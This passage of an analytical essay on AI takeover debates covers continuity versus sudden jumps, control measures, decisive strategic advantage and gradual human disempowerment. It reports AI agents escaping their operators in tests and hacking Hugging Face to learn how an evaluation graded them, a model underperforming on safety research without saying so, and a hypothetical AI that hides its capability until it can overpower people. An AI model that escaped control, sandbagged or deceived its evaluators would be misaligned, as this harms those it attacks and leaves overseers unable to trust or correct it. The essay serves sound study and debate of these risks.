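These figures count people who have tried AI, so they are compatible with the small share of work hours. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan for obvious flaws also remains in charge of the treatment. But the group makes a good point that hours of use are a poor measure of influence. It cites press reports that officials may have used a chatbot to work out American tariffs in 2025, which the government denied. Whether or not those reports are true, a chatbot can produce a tariff formula in one short conversation, and no survey of working hours would pick that up.

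The group's scenario depends on AI laboratories, governments and armed forces, not typical workers. Laboratories face little regulation, know how to use AI and already use it in their own research. The American defence department had just signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their essay because it involves secret capabilities and needs separate analysis. That limit is reasonable for an essay, but it leaves out one of the adopters that could do the most damage. Hanson's argument about competing suppliers was also weakest for armies.

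Uber and Cruise moved fast on self-driving cars and had to give up, so the most aggressive adopter does not always win. But they operated on public roads, where everyone could see a crash and a regulator could revoke a licence. Outsiders cannot see most of what a laboratory's AI agents do, and the laboratory needs no licence to use them. The AI Futures Project therefore seems right about research laboratories, though largely wrong about robotaxis.

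### Can AI shorten the later stages?

The group also disputes that learning from the real world has to be slow. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some drive passably after ten or twenty hours, so the two decades that self-driving cars needed may only show that current AI learns inefficiently from data. The group expects AI to improve at this, as at everything else. A commenter who had taught adults to ride motorcycles objected that learners seem to start with much of the skill, perhaps from evolution, which AI developers could not easily copy.

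Even an AI that learned perfectly would have trouble proving that it was safe. In the United States, a little over one person dies per 100 million miles driven. After n miles without a death, one can be 95% confident that the true death rate is below about 3/n per mile. A self-driving system would therefore have to drive about 250 million miles without killing anyone before its record alone showed that it was no deadlier than human drivers. Faster learning does not reduce that number. Regulators could accept other evidence, such as simulations or minor crashes, or require no proof at all, so how much this slows AI down depends on whether anyone insists on such a record.

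The two sides disagree less about the shape of progress than it seems. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's part in AI research to grow gradually, with no single moment at which recursive self-improvement (AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems) begins. The AI Futures Project agrees, and its model has no discontinuities. It compares its curve to the face of Mount Everest, which is very steep even though every point is only slightly higher than the one a millimetre away. They disagree about how fast progress will be and whether a sufficiently capable AI could remove obstacles in the outside world, for example by helping to rewrite regulations.

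The group accepts ordinary control measures while AI is close to human level. These could give people time to find better ones, and might work indefinitely if AI never became much more capable. But the group expects them to fail against an AI far cleverer than its overseers. It compares them to security advice that protects people against common criminals but not against a determined intelligence agency. Agencies that face such opponents also worry about whether their own employees are loyal, which a password policy can't ensure. Control measures can limit what a disloyal AI does, but they become less dependable as the AI gets better at finding gaps nobody thought to close.

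The remaining disagreement is over how to act under uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk because further research might show the true risk to be zero. They treat nuclear war differently because its probability reflects uncertainty about how events will turn out. The AI Futures Project thinks this difference is one of degree. It cites early March 2020, when some people dismissed fears of a pandemic because those fears rested on unproven assumptions. It also thinks even a danger several decades away would be worth preparing for. Still, it describes Narayanan and Kapoor as about 75% allies because both sides want transparency requirements, whistleblower protections and incident reporting.

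### Two testable predictions

Narayanan and Kapoor think ordinary control methods will be enough, partly because they doubt that AI will become much more capable than people who use AI. They make this doubt testable by predicting that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, especially when those people work in teams with simple software, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

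The argument about forecasting is that many events depend heavily on chance, and that good human forecasters are already close to the limit chance places on accuracy. Suppose a candidate has a 60% chance of winning an election. Forecasters often measure their error by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as one for a win and zero for a loss. A perfect forecaster says 60% and has an expected error of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, which is only slightly better than the 0.25 expected for someone who says 50%.

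This argument only works for questions that are nearly as unpredictable as a coin toss, and nobody knows how many are. The AI Futures Project points out that the best human forecasting has repeatedly improved. "Superforecasters" (people whom researchers selected for their record of accurate predictions) did better than pundits, and teams of superforecasters with better statistical tools did better still. At each earlier stage, an observer could have mistaken the best forecasters of the time for the limit. The group concedes that forecasting is a well-chosen example and that there may not be much room left for improvement. It sees no more reason to expect a ceiling on persuasion than on forecasting, since a few people are already far more charismatic than the rest.

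*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response to the essay, calls such predictions "now-falsified or soon-to-be falsified", which leaves open how many have already failed. That will depend on the test used. Narayanan and Kapoor did not say exactly how much to allow for human weaknesses such as impatience. An AI that beats members of the public at forecasting would not refute them, because their prediction compares AI with trained teams. On persuasion, they object that existing experiments require too little sacrifice from participants. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, for example, tested whether a model could talk people into giving a £20 bonus to charity, which many would do anyway.

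The persuasion prediction matters more for control. If the payments agent could talk the accounts staff into lifting its limits, the limits would protect the company only while the agent didn't try to remove them. Even if the prediction held, the staff might not be safe. Human fraudsters already talk people out of their savings, and an AI only as good as the best of them could try the same on thousands of employees at once.

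### Conditions added in 2026

By 2026 the authors had added more conditions to their view. In his July keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul, Narayanan said that the framework was correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", for example through recursive self-improvement.

He thought nothing a company achieved in its laboratory was likely to cause such a break. "Recursive self-improvement" could mean a model that tries thousands of small changes to its own design and keeps those that work, which resembles software that has existed for years. It could also mean AI that replaces all the world's AI researchers. He saw no reason why the first kind should automatically lead to humanlike AI, an AI-run economy or superintelligence. A new medicine would still need clinical trials, which can take 10 to 15 years. He expected AI to transform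 the economy over a couple of decades even if models stopped improving, as people dealt with the obstacles one by one.

This argument counters the claim that a laboratory breakthrough would immediately put everyone out of work. It works less well against the concern of the AI Futures Project, which is about an AI that does dangerous things inside or near the laboratory that built it. Such an AI could launch a cyberattack without the delay that clinical trials impose on new cures.

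Kapoor and Narayanan conceded part of this in May 2026, when they wrote in the newsletter named after their essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Their case on misuse therefore rests on a separate argument, that society can build up its defences faster than attackers can exploit new tools. Slow adoption can make it harder to put those defences in place, because a hospital that takes years to approve any new software will also take years to approve better security software.

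In several incidents, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of control during tests. In the best-known case, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. After these incidents, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) wrote in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop and test AI. They also said they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields, such as hacking.

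This is a significant change from a year earlier, when they summarised their thesis by saying that the benefits and risks of AI arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. When agents attack another company during a test, the risk arises before the slow stages of adoption begin.

Kapoor and Narayanan nevertheless think the incidents support their belief in continuity. The agents misbehaved while they were still far from able to cause serious harm, they were bad at covering their tracks, and the public reaction was fierce. People got the warning that the correction loop relies on. This does support their view, although investigators are bound to find mostly the agents that hide badly, so the incidents are weak evidence about how many hid well. Kapoor and Narayanan also say that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. The company did not apply those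 methods, although it had them and had time to use them.

In September 2026, Narayanan commented on a chart of how much of its own research Anthropic had automated. He wrote that people would remain a bottleneck even if AI could do every task that anyone could clearly specify, because the work that connects the tasks is hard to define. He called this bottleneck a good thing, "essential for remaining in control". He thinks people don't need to check every task as long as they look at the process in enough places and invest in understanding it. He thinks full recursive self-improvement, with no people in the process, could break that balance, and he considers it a better target for regulation than computing power.

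The original essay mostly described slow adoption as a fact about how societies absorb technology. A bottleneck that people have to defend is different, because a laboratory may gain a lead over its competitors by removing it. The essay made the same point when it warned that less careful firms would outcompete those whose managers approve every decision. Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, argue that total automation is only one direction AI could take and that developers could do more to build systems that work alongside people. But a laboratory that did so would have to trust its competitors to do the same, unless a government required them to.

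## The case that gradual progress still ends in an untested step or a single winner

Hanson relies on competition to keep AI correctable, and Narayanan and Kapoor rely on time. There are two arguments that people could lose control of AI even if it improves in small steps. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, argue that one of those steps will produce the first AI able to overpower people, and that nobody can rehearse for it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, has argued that one project could get far enough ahead to dominate the others without a sudden leap.

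### The first AI that could win

Yudkowsky and Soares made their case in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The part that matters here has four premises.

1. AI can become capable enough to overpower humanity.
2. Such an AI will pursue goals, and current training methods don't reliably determine which ones.
3. While AI is too weak to overpower people, they can see it fail and learn from the failure. Once it is strong enough, a failure may leave nobody in a position to learn anything.
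4. Developers therefore have to work out their safety methods on AIs that could not have won.

The methods therefore face their first real test when a failure would be final. *The Problem* (Bensinger et al., 2025), a MIRI introduction to the subject that Yudkowsky and Soares co-wrote, defends the first premise with the record of AI in games. In about a year, Go programs went from never beating a human professional to never losing to one. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so this is weak evidence about how quickly AI could learn to defeat a government, but it does show that AI progress need not stop at human ability.

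None of the premises concerns the size of the steps. Suppose an AI needs a score of 100 on some scale to overpower people, and developers build systems that score 85, 90, 95 and then 100. The last step is no bigger than the others. Moving up one point at a time would give the developers more practice, but when they built their first system that scored 100, all their experience would still come from systems that scored less. In a comment on *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, Yudkowsky wrote that continuous motion from one side of this line to the other "does not change the need to generalize across them". He complained that some audiences always hear this as a claim about sudden takeoff or about a single dominant AI.

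The argument challenges the warning condition, the assumption that early failures resemble later ones. A charity faces a mild version of the problem when it promotes a bookkeeper. The bookkeeper starts with the petty cash, moves on to the monthly bills, and after ten years can empty the account and leave the country. An honest bookkeeper and a patient thief would both have a clean record up to that point. The charity can still reasonably trust the bookkeeper because people have long experience of bookkeepers who could have stolen and didn't, but nobody has comparable experience with AIs that could have taken over.

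### Is there a single threshold?

The "non-review" objects that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss accidents with nuclear reactors and spacecraft but leave out the reactors that worked and the spacecraft that came home. Leaving them out makes sense only if there is one threshold beyond which everything is lost. Their book compares AI development to climbing a ladder in the dark, where each rung brings a larger reward and the top one explodes and kills everyone. The reviewer thinks experience with AI so far does not support this picture.

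That experience can't settle the matter, since it all comes from less capable AIs. But the reviewer is right to question the single threshold. The power to take over probably won't appear all at once. An early AI might have a 5% chance of succeeding if it tried, and its successors 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%. If the first AI with bad goals tried at 5%, people would have a 95% chance of surviving the attempt, and if they did, they would have a very clear warning. If it and its successors waited for 80%, the same smooth rise in ability would produce no warning. So getting a warning depends mainly on whether AIs with bad goals would be patient. Many of the AI agents that have misbehaved so far have been reckless, which is some comfort, though AIs may become more patient as they become more capable.

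Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, makes a similar point in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). He expects people to gradually lose the ability to change course, with no identifiable moment of loss, but still finds it useful to speak of a point of no return. The argument still holds if the loss is gradual, because it requires only a period in which failures stop being recoverable. If anything, developers are worse off if they can't tell exactly when that period begins.

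The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, accepts that there is a gap between safe situations and "dangerous inputs", his term for situations in which an AI could really succeed in going rogue. He proposes that developers first get an AI to follow instructions in safe situations. They would then make sure that it was not faking its good behaviour, and study how its behaviour carries over between different kinds of safe situation until they could predict what it would do in a dangerous one. Finally, they would give it instructions that rule out going rogue.

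Engineers understand steel well enough to calculate what load a bridge will bear, so they don't have to test it by loading it until it collapses. Predicting untested behavior is harder for AI because an AI system, unlike steel, may behave differently when it is being watched.

### Can developers still get a warning?

In his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano said that AI systems can notice when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants (Gibbs 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, an OpenAI researcher with over fifteen years in the field writes that developers are losing the ability to find out how models behave when the models believe nobody is watching. The researcher predicts that future experiments will reveal almost nothing new about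 this, and that models will increasingly seem aligned even when they are not.

"Almost nothing" seems too strong. Developers can learn from what agents do in real use, and they can study a model's internal workings as well as its answers. But if the researcher is even partly right, a clean test result becomes weaker evidence with each generation of models, and developers rely heavily on those results when deciding whether to release the next one.

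A warning can also fail when a fault is absent from one model and present in the next. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, and that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, hardly showed this failure. Even careful study of the older model would therefore have given little warning of it.

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that people will act on the warnings they do get. On the book's website, *Will there be warning shots?* describes the "Lemoine effect", named after a Google engineer who said in 2022 that a chatbot was sentient. The first people to raise an alarm raise it too early, others rightly dismiss it, and by the time the alarm is justified, people no longer treat it as news. They expect the same to happen with AIs' attempts to escape. They also expect that any obvious disaster will involve a fairly weak AI,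 because one strong enough to kill everyone would not make a clumsy mistake that gave people time to shut it down. They advise reacting to the warnings that already exist.

The events of 2026 fit this account only partly. According to the timeline in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), AI agents began escaping their operators' control inside OpenAI in May and soon reached the internet. In July they started hacking other companies. OpenAI gave a partial account at the end of that month, and in August outsiders learned that the incidents had been considerably worse than it had disclosed. The warning therefore reached the public about two to three months late.

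However, the prediction that nobody would care looks wrong so far. Kapoor and Narayanan describe the public reaction as fierce, and the OpenAI researcher's statement refers to recent proposals by the heads of the leading AI developers for third-party oversight and international coordination. Proposals are easy to make, and it is too early to say whether much will come of these.

Hubinger (2025) remains very worried about future models, although he calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic. He even thinks he might trust the considered values of his favourite, Claude 3 Opus, slightly more than those of a typical person. These views are consistent if future models will differ from current ones in ways that matter, as Yudkowsky and Soares claim.

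### Christiano's reply in 2021

In their 2021 debate, Christiano argued against Yudkowsky that developers will build weaker systems before they build a dangerous one. As *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises it, anyone who can build something impressive now could probably have built a slightly less impressive but still useful version a little earlier. AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is excellent at it. A system that scores 95 will therefore be in wide use before anyone builds one that scores 100. People can test it, governments have time to get involved, and the weaker AIs can help check the stronger ones.

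Yudkowsky replied that some inventions have no slightly worse version. A country either has a nuclear bomb or it doesn't, and the Wright brothers built the first aeroplane that flew, rather than a larger model of one that had failed. He also pointed to evolution, where a chimpanzee's brain has roughly four times as many neurons as a rhesus monkey's, and a human brain has roughly four times as many as a chimpanzee's. The first increase changed little, but the second led to language, mathematics and spacecraft.

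Christiano granted that the comparison was awkward for him, but thought it was flawed because evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to invent things. A small change could therefore unlock a large gain in that ability. AI companies do select for usefulness, so he thought they would not leave a gain of that size unexploited for long. Yudkowsky partly accepted this and said that the curve should look "at least somewhat different" when developers aim for general ability, but he didn't think this established that milder versions would come first.

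Christiano seems to have had the stronger case in this exchange about how large the steps would be, but Yudkowsky's other argument does not depend on their size. Weaker systems are useful for practice only if their failures resemble those of stronger ones, and useful as helpers only if people can trust them. Kim and colleagues found that models mark shared mistakes as correct, which is a reason for some doubt about that trust even when no model is hiding anything.

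Regulation was one of two reasons Yudkowsky gave for why progress could look sudden even if the underlying trend were smooth. Governments can keep a moderately useful AI off the market for years, but they can't delay a catastrophe that doesn't require their approval. He said, apparently seriously, that AI might destroy the world before an ordinary person could buy a self-driving car.

The other was deception. An AI whose IQ doubles every six months might now be at 200 and believe it needs 800 to build a weapon that could defeat humanity. It would reach 800 in a year, so its best plan would be to act less intelligent than it is until then. Observers would see a year of disappointing progress followed by a disaster.

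These views led to different predictions, but few that anyone could check soon. Christiano still expected world output to double over four years before it doubled in one, and over eight years before it doubled in two. Yudkowsky doubted that the slower doublings would come first. They also estimated the chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, by 2025. Christiano said about 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Yudkowsky had given this outcome about twice the probability that Christiano had, so it is modest evidence in his favour, though it bears more on the speed of progress than on the size of its steps.

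### Christiano's view in November 2026

Five years later, Christiano sounds much more alarmed. In a November 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Paul Christiano* (2026), he puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down. He thinks the risk of an AI takeover in that year is closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher than 10% if developers go ahead at full speed. Christiano now heads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he gave the interview as a private citizen.

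He is alarmed because AI is automating more and more of its own development, not because he has adopted Yudkowsky's picture of a secret ingredient. This process could be continuous and still very fast. According to Gibbs, he told his audience in Toronto that AI might go from fairly moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Mowshowitz remarks that Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, apart from the dates.

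But the dates matter a great deal, because Christiano's hopes in 2021 rested on having time. At 3% a year, world output grows by about 13% in four years, far short of doubling. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and soon doubled output within a year, no four-year doubling would have come first, and by his own test the takeoff would have been fast. It could still count as slow if superintelligence took many years to affect the economy, but Christiano says there is "very little chance" that a transition on this timescale would look smooth.

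He now worries mainly about speed and leverage. He thinks developers' security is too weak for them to slow down safely later. Suppose a laboratory found that its newest model was becoming uncontrollable and stopped work on it. If another country had already stolen the model or the methods behind it, the laboratory would have to choose between resuming work it considered dangerous and watching a rival continue it.

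Constantin reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026) that, according to Christiano, "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of their work on algorithms. Christiano therefore wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them, which he thinks would take months, possibly a year. He admits few people share this view.

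He also worries that an AI could weaken people's ability to respond as a group by recruiting human allies and setting people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government then tried to shut it down, ordinary citizens might be unable to tell whether to blame the AI, the government, or a technology company. This usefully extends Yudkowsky's argument to a failure that people notice but can't agree on how to fix.

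According to Patel's summary, Christiano thinks that better ways of grading AI's work will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of controlling superintelligence. He hopes that AIs will find a solution during the transition. This keeps part of his earlier reply, but in 2021 he expected weaker AIs to help during years of preparation. They would now have to help within months, on a problem that people had not already solved.

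### A decisive lead without a jump

In a 2019 post, *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo assumed Christiano's picture of the future, which was like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Many readers had concluded from this picture that no single project could come to dominate, because others would always be close behind. Kokotajlo thought there was at least a 30% chance that one project would be able to dominate. His argument does not require any AI to escape human control.

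He began by asking how large a lead would have been decisive in the industrial era. His answer was about 30 years. If the Germany of 1939 had somehow appeared in the world of 1910, with its tanks and aircraft, it could probably have defeated every other country combined. He then divided by Christiano's speed-up:

30 years ÷ 10 = 3 years

30 years ÷ 100 = 0.3 years, or a little under four months

Leads of a few months to a few years are common, though a lead of 30 years over all rivals sounds absurd. The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union followed in August 1949. Britain completed HMS Dreadnought, a battleship that made older ones obsolete, about three years before Germany had its first equivalent. The Soviet Union put a satellite into orbit in October 1957, less than four months before the United States did. None of these leads let one country take over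 the world, but if technology had been moving ten times as fast, a four-year lead would have equaled 40 years of progress at the actual pace.

Smooth progress can by itself give one laboratory a large lead. Suppose one laboratory stays six months behind another, and some measure of the leader's ability doubles every year. The follower then has about 70% of the leader's ability. If the doubling time shrinks to a month, the follower has only one sixty-fourth, even though it is still six months behind. Neither laboratory has made a leap, and the follower has not slowed down. This is a good reply to AI Impacts' suggestion that a decisive strategic advantage arguably requires a large discontinuity somewhere.

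The argument is weak because it assumes that the lead stays the same length. In a 2021 review of his own post, Kokotajlo wrote that one of its key arguments was importantly flawed. If everything happens ten times as fast, rivals may also copy, spy and catch up ten times as fast. The four-year lead would then last about five months and amount to only four years of industrial-era progress, far short of 30.

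How much a lead would shrink depends on what the followers lack. Thieves can copy a trained model in days, but a country without advanced chip factories would need far longer to build them, however clever its AI is. The poor security that worries Christiano would therefore make a single winner less likely, at least among rivals with enough computers to run a stolen model, but it would also leave several parties with an AI that none of them knew how to control. A laboratory that fixed its security would be better able both to slow down and to keep a decisive lead.

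The estimate of 30 years is also rough, because the Germany of 1939, placed in the world of 1910, would have needed fuel and spare parts that nobody could supply. And having a decisive weapon does not determine how its owner will act. The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to take over the world, although it had few bombs in those years. Kokotajlo claimed only that a project would be able to take over. He thought a responsible one might hold back, or use its position to help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AI projects.

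Since then, Kokotajlo has come to expect the dangerous period soon. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he gives more than a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. His opponent, the researcher Ege Erdil, says about 20%, and both think a serious plan is necessary at either probability. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Kokotajlo proposes a verified agreement between the United States and China to slow down, be radically transparent and spread AI broadly. Each part would make a secret, decisive lead harder to obtain. He thinks world output might double every year even under the slowdown, so he doesn't present the plan as a return to ordinary economic life.

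### One project in control

A sudden leap by one project would be better than gradual progress in at least one respect. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out that a project with a large lead could do everything right without first winning over legislators and competitors.

A large lead also gives a laboratory time to work on safety. A laboratory that is two years ahead can spend a year on safety and still be first, but one that is two weeks ahead loses its lead if it takes a month to investigate a strange test result. Christiano described the second situation in Toronto, where he warned of a "race to the bottom" among developers who each reason that if they don't build the next system, somebody else will. Hanson relies on close competition to protect customers, but it also makes it harder for any supplier to stop.

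This advantage depends on the project being able to direct its AI and using its time for caution. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument applies to the first condition, because the leader still has to build the first system that could overpower people. As for caution, OpenAI's agents misbehaved for weeks before outsiders heard about it, and a project with no close rivals and a secret to keep would face even less scrutiny. If the project made a mistake, nobody else would have an AI capable of containing the damage.

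If one project were the only supplier of superintelligence, everyone else would be unable to switch to a competitor and would have to hope that the people in charge were decent and stayed that way. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse list "human takeover" by whoever controls superintelligence among the main dangers, separately from takeover by the AI itself. A project that had solved every technical problem would have excellent operator control, and could use it to end collective influence.

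## The case that control is lost without any jump

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose collective influence even if nobody tried to take it from them, through a long series of ordinary decisions to give work to AI because AI does it better or more cheaply. Their argument for this gradual disempowerment has six claims.

1. Economies, governments and other large social systems serve human interests fairly well.
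2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. A system that relies on AI in place of people will serve human interests less well.
4. AI may outcompete people for important roles, partly because it pursues its instructions more ruthlessly, and this could push the system even further from what people want.
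5. When one system stops serving people, others may follow. Powerful companies, for example, have long influenced governments.
6. People could therefore lose power bit by bit, perhaps permanently, and in the extreme case could die out.

None of this requires an AI to have goals of its own or to disobey anyone. The first claim seems fairly well supported, since people have generally become richer, longer-lived and more numerous despite wars and pollution. The third needs more defence. Democracies mostly treat pensioners well even though they do no paid work, but pensioners vote, and the workers who pay for their pensions expect to grow old themselves. It is much harder to say how a whole population that nobody needed would fare, because no country has had one.

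### Explicit and implicit steering

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of influence in *Position*, a shorter version of their paper for a machine-learning conference. People influence an institution explicitly when they act to change what it does, for example by voting, choosing what to buy or going on strike. They influence it implicitly when it has to take account of them simply because it needs their work.

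Suppose a minister wants the tax office to harass political opponents. The minister needs inspectors to open the files, lawyers to draft the letters and clerks to send them. Some will refuse, some will work slowly, and one may call a newspaper. The minister can guess this, and so probably never gives the order. If software does all this work, the minister only has to give it one instruction.

Implicit steering is easy to miss because nobody has to do anything. The clerks in this example did not vote or protest, and there is no record of the order the minister decided not to give. A country could lose this protection while its constitution, courts and elections stayed the same.

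Explicit steering also depends on implicit steering more than the division suggests. A strike is a deliberate act, but it works only if the employer needs the strikers. An election removes a government only because soldiers, police officers and officials stop obeying the loser. If AI did most of the work of the state, people could still vote for what they wanted, but fewer of them could make the loser leave.

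David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, told the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours that Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries because the states needed them, and that freedom and private property happened to be the best way to produce growth. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. This is too simple, because slave owners needed their slaves too. Being needed protects people mainly when they are also free to withhold their work. But Duvenaud's argument still works if people who are no longer needed lose one of their main protections.

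### How the loss would spread

80,000 Hours, summarizing Kulveit and colleagues' argument, describes a process that begins with AI benefiting its early adopters. A financial firm uses AI to trade and earns more than its rivals, so the rivals buy AI too. Politicians use AI advisers to win elections and keep voters happy. None of these early adopters feels a loss of power, and most have gained some.

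The trouble in the economy starts when people try to change course. If a company's board overrules its AI and the share price falls because the AI's strategy was better, the next board learns not to interfere. Meanwhile, wages shrink as a share of income, so a smaller share of production responds to what households buy. A growing part of the economy might consist of companies that sell chips, electricity and software to one another.

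Government officials may no longer know enough about the systems that run public services to change them. They could switch the systems off, but the people who used to do the work will have left. And if the government relies on company taxes, as in the haulage example, it has less reason to listen to voters who complain.

Culture matters because it shapes what people want. Media companies might use AI to make entertainment more and more addictive, and the same techniques can sell a political programme. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that AI removes an economic limit on culture, a point their critic Tom Davidson accepts. A way of life that stopped people from working used to die out, because its followers went hungry or lost out to more productive neighbours. Once AI does the work, a movement that taught people to spend every waking hour in a simulated world could keep spreading, because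 its followers would still get fed.

Each of these changes makes the others harder to correct, even if nobody lies or breaks the law. Suppose voters want a heavy tax on AI companies to make up for lost wages. The finance ministry's AI predicts, correctly, that several companies will move abroad and that revenue will fall. Campaigners appeal to the public, but most of what people read and watch comes from AI, much of it paid for by the companies that would owe the tax. A boycott achieves little because households are no longer important customers.

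Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a set of rough notes with the most detailed criticism of the paper, raises a good question about these links. If the economy, the state and culture reinforce one another, and all three serve people reasonably well at the start, why wouldn't each keep the others serving people? Rich citizens would pay for media they like and vote for governments that protect their wealth.

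Links of this kind amplify a push in either direction, so the argument requires an initial push. Kulveit and colleagues think it comes from AI replacing human labour. One of them replied to Davidson that the change might also begin in culture, if people came to believe that handing power to AI as fast as possible was good. Davidson agreed that ordinary economic competition could encourage such beliefs, since people like to think well of their work.

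### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people lose most of their share of wealth and influence but may still live comfortably. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure even their basic needs.

People's share of income can shrink even while everybody gets richer. If human income grows by 3% a year while the whole economy grows by 10%, then after 30 years people have about 2.4 times their original income, but the economy is more than 17 times as large. If people began with all the income, they would end up with about 14% of it.

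Most people might not mind losing control this way, and some would call the result a utopia. Davidson thinks it could be a grave mistake to refuse to hand decisions to AI that was more competent and better motivated than people, who are often selfish and closed-minded. He has a point, since a patient loses nothing worth keeping by letting a surgeon operate. But the patient can choose another surgeon next time. The handover to AI would have to go right the first time, because people would then depend on the goodwill of systems they could no longer replace.

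A relative loss could also become an absolute one. People need land, energy and water, and so do data centres and factories. If the AI economy kept growing faster than human income, it could eventually outbid people for these things, even if they had more money than earlier generations. A government could reserve farmland and power for its citizens if they still had enough influence to make it do so.

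### Two related accounts

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises a different gradual scenario, published by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh in 2025. In it, AI causes many harms that are each survivable, such as manipulation, security breaches, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights, but that together wear down a society's ability to recover. A country that has lost trusted news and full employment might be brought down by a cyberattack it could once have absorbed.

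Kasirzadeh's account ends in collapse, whereas in Kulveit and colleagues' account institutions may run better than ever but for the wrong purposes. Frequent breakdowns before a collapse would give people something to complain about, even if they misjudged how close the system was to failing. The second kind of failure would be easier to miss, because a company that earns record profits with hardly any staff looks like a success.

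In his 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like*, Christiano argues that AI is good at achieving what people can measure, which only stands in for what they care about. If a police force asked AI to reduce the number of reported crimes, for example, the AI might discourage people from reporting them. For a while, people would notice such problems and choose better measures. But as society grew more complicated, they would need AI to find the problems too, and would have to judge that AI by yet another measure. Christiano expected human reasoning to lose influence to systems that were better at hitting their targets.

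In this account, a correction loop works at first and then falls behind. This requires AI that pursues the wrong target, and Davidson thinks the most distinctive version of gradual disempowerment does too. He doubts that such a half-aligned state could last, because millions of AIs might spend years working on alignment at over 100 times human speed. If they were loyal enough to try, they would probably make AI more loyal. If they sabotaged the work, the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover.

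Kulveit replied below the post that his scenario doesn't require such a halfway state. It can happen with AI that does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wishes in a way that is "not egregiously bad". A developer who wants to beat a competitor can cause plenty of disempowerment with an AI that helps as asked.

### Would owners lose influence too?

Davidson's main objection is that people would still own property. If AI does all the work and cannot own property, all income goes to the human owners of capital. Even if AIs earned wages, developers could copy them so easily that competition would push those wages down to the cost of the computers they run on. A government could also tax the AIs' income at more than 50% and give the money to people.

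So Davidson expects a few people to hold enormous power, and he sees little reason why this elite would lose it too. He guesses that everyone losing power, in a world that has solved the technical problem of alignment, is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Kulveit replied that ownership depends on a state that enforces it. Davidson asked why it would depend on the state any more than it does now. Another participant's answer seems right. Somebody who loses their savings today can still go to work, but a person who lives entirely on investments or state payments could lose everything through a single change in the law.

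Kulveit also argued that money collected in somebody's name need not be under their control. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from offices that collected customs duties from about the thirteenth century. Early kings had a large say in what these offices collected and could spend the money, but the present king has hardly any say in either. In the same way, an investor might own a fund whose AI managers make every decision, and a president might sign whatever a ministry's AI produces.

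A commenter objected that kings lost their power through violence or fear of it, not through gradual, peaceful change. Charles I of England fought Parliament and was beheaded, James II was overthrown, and Louis XVI of France was guillotined. Later British kings gave up their remaining power because they had seen what happened to the others. In the commenter's view, the history of monarchy resembles a violent AI takeover in a few countries followed by peaceful surrender in the rest. The commenter is right about how kings lost power, so kings are a poor example of losing control without conflict, but they still illustrate Kulveit's narrower point that a title can outlast the power that went with it.

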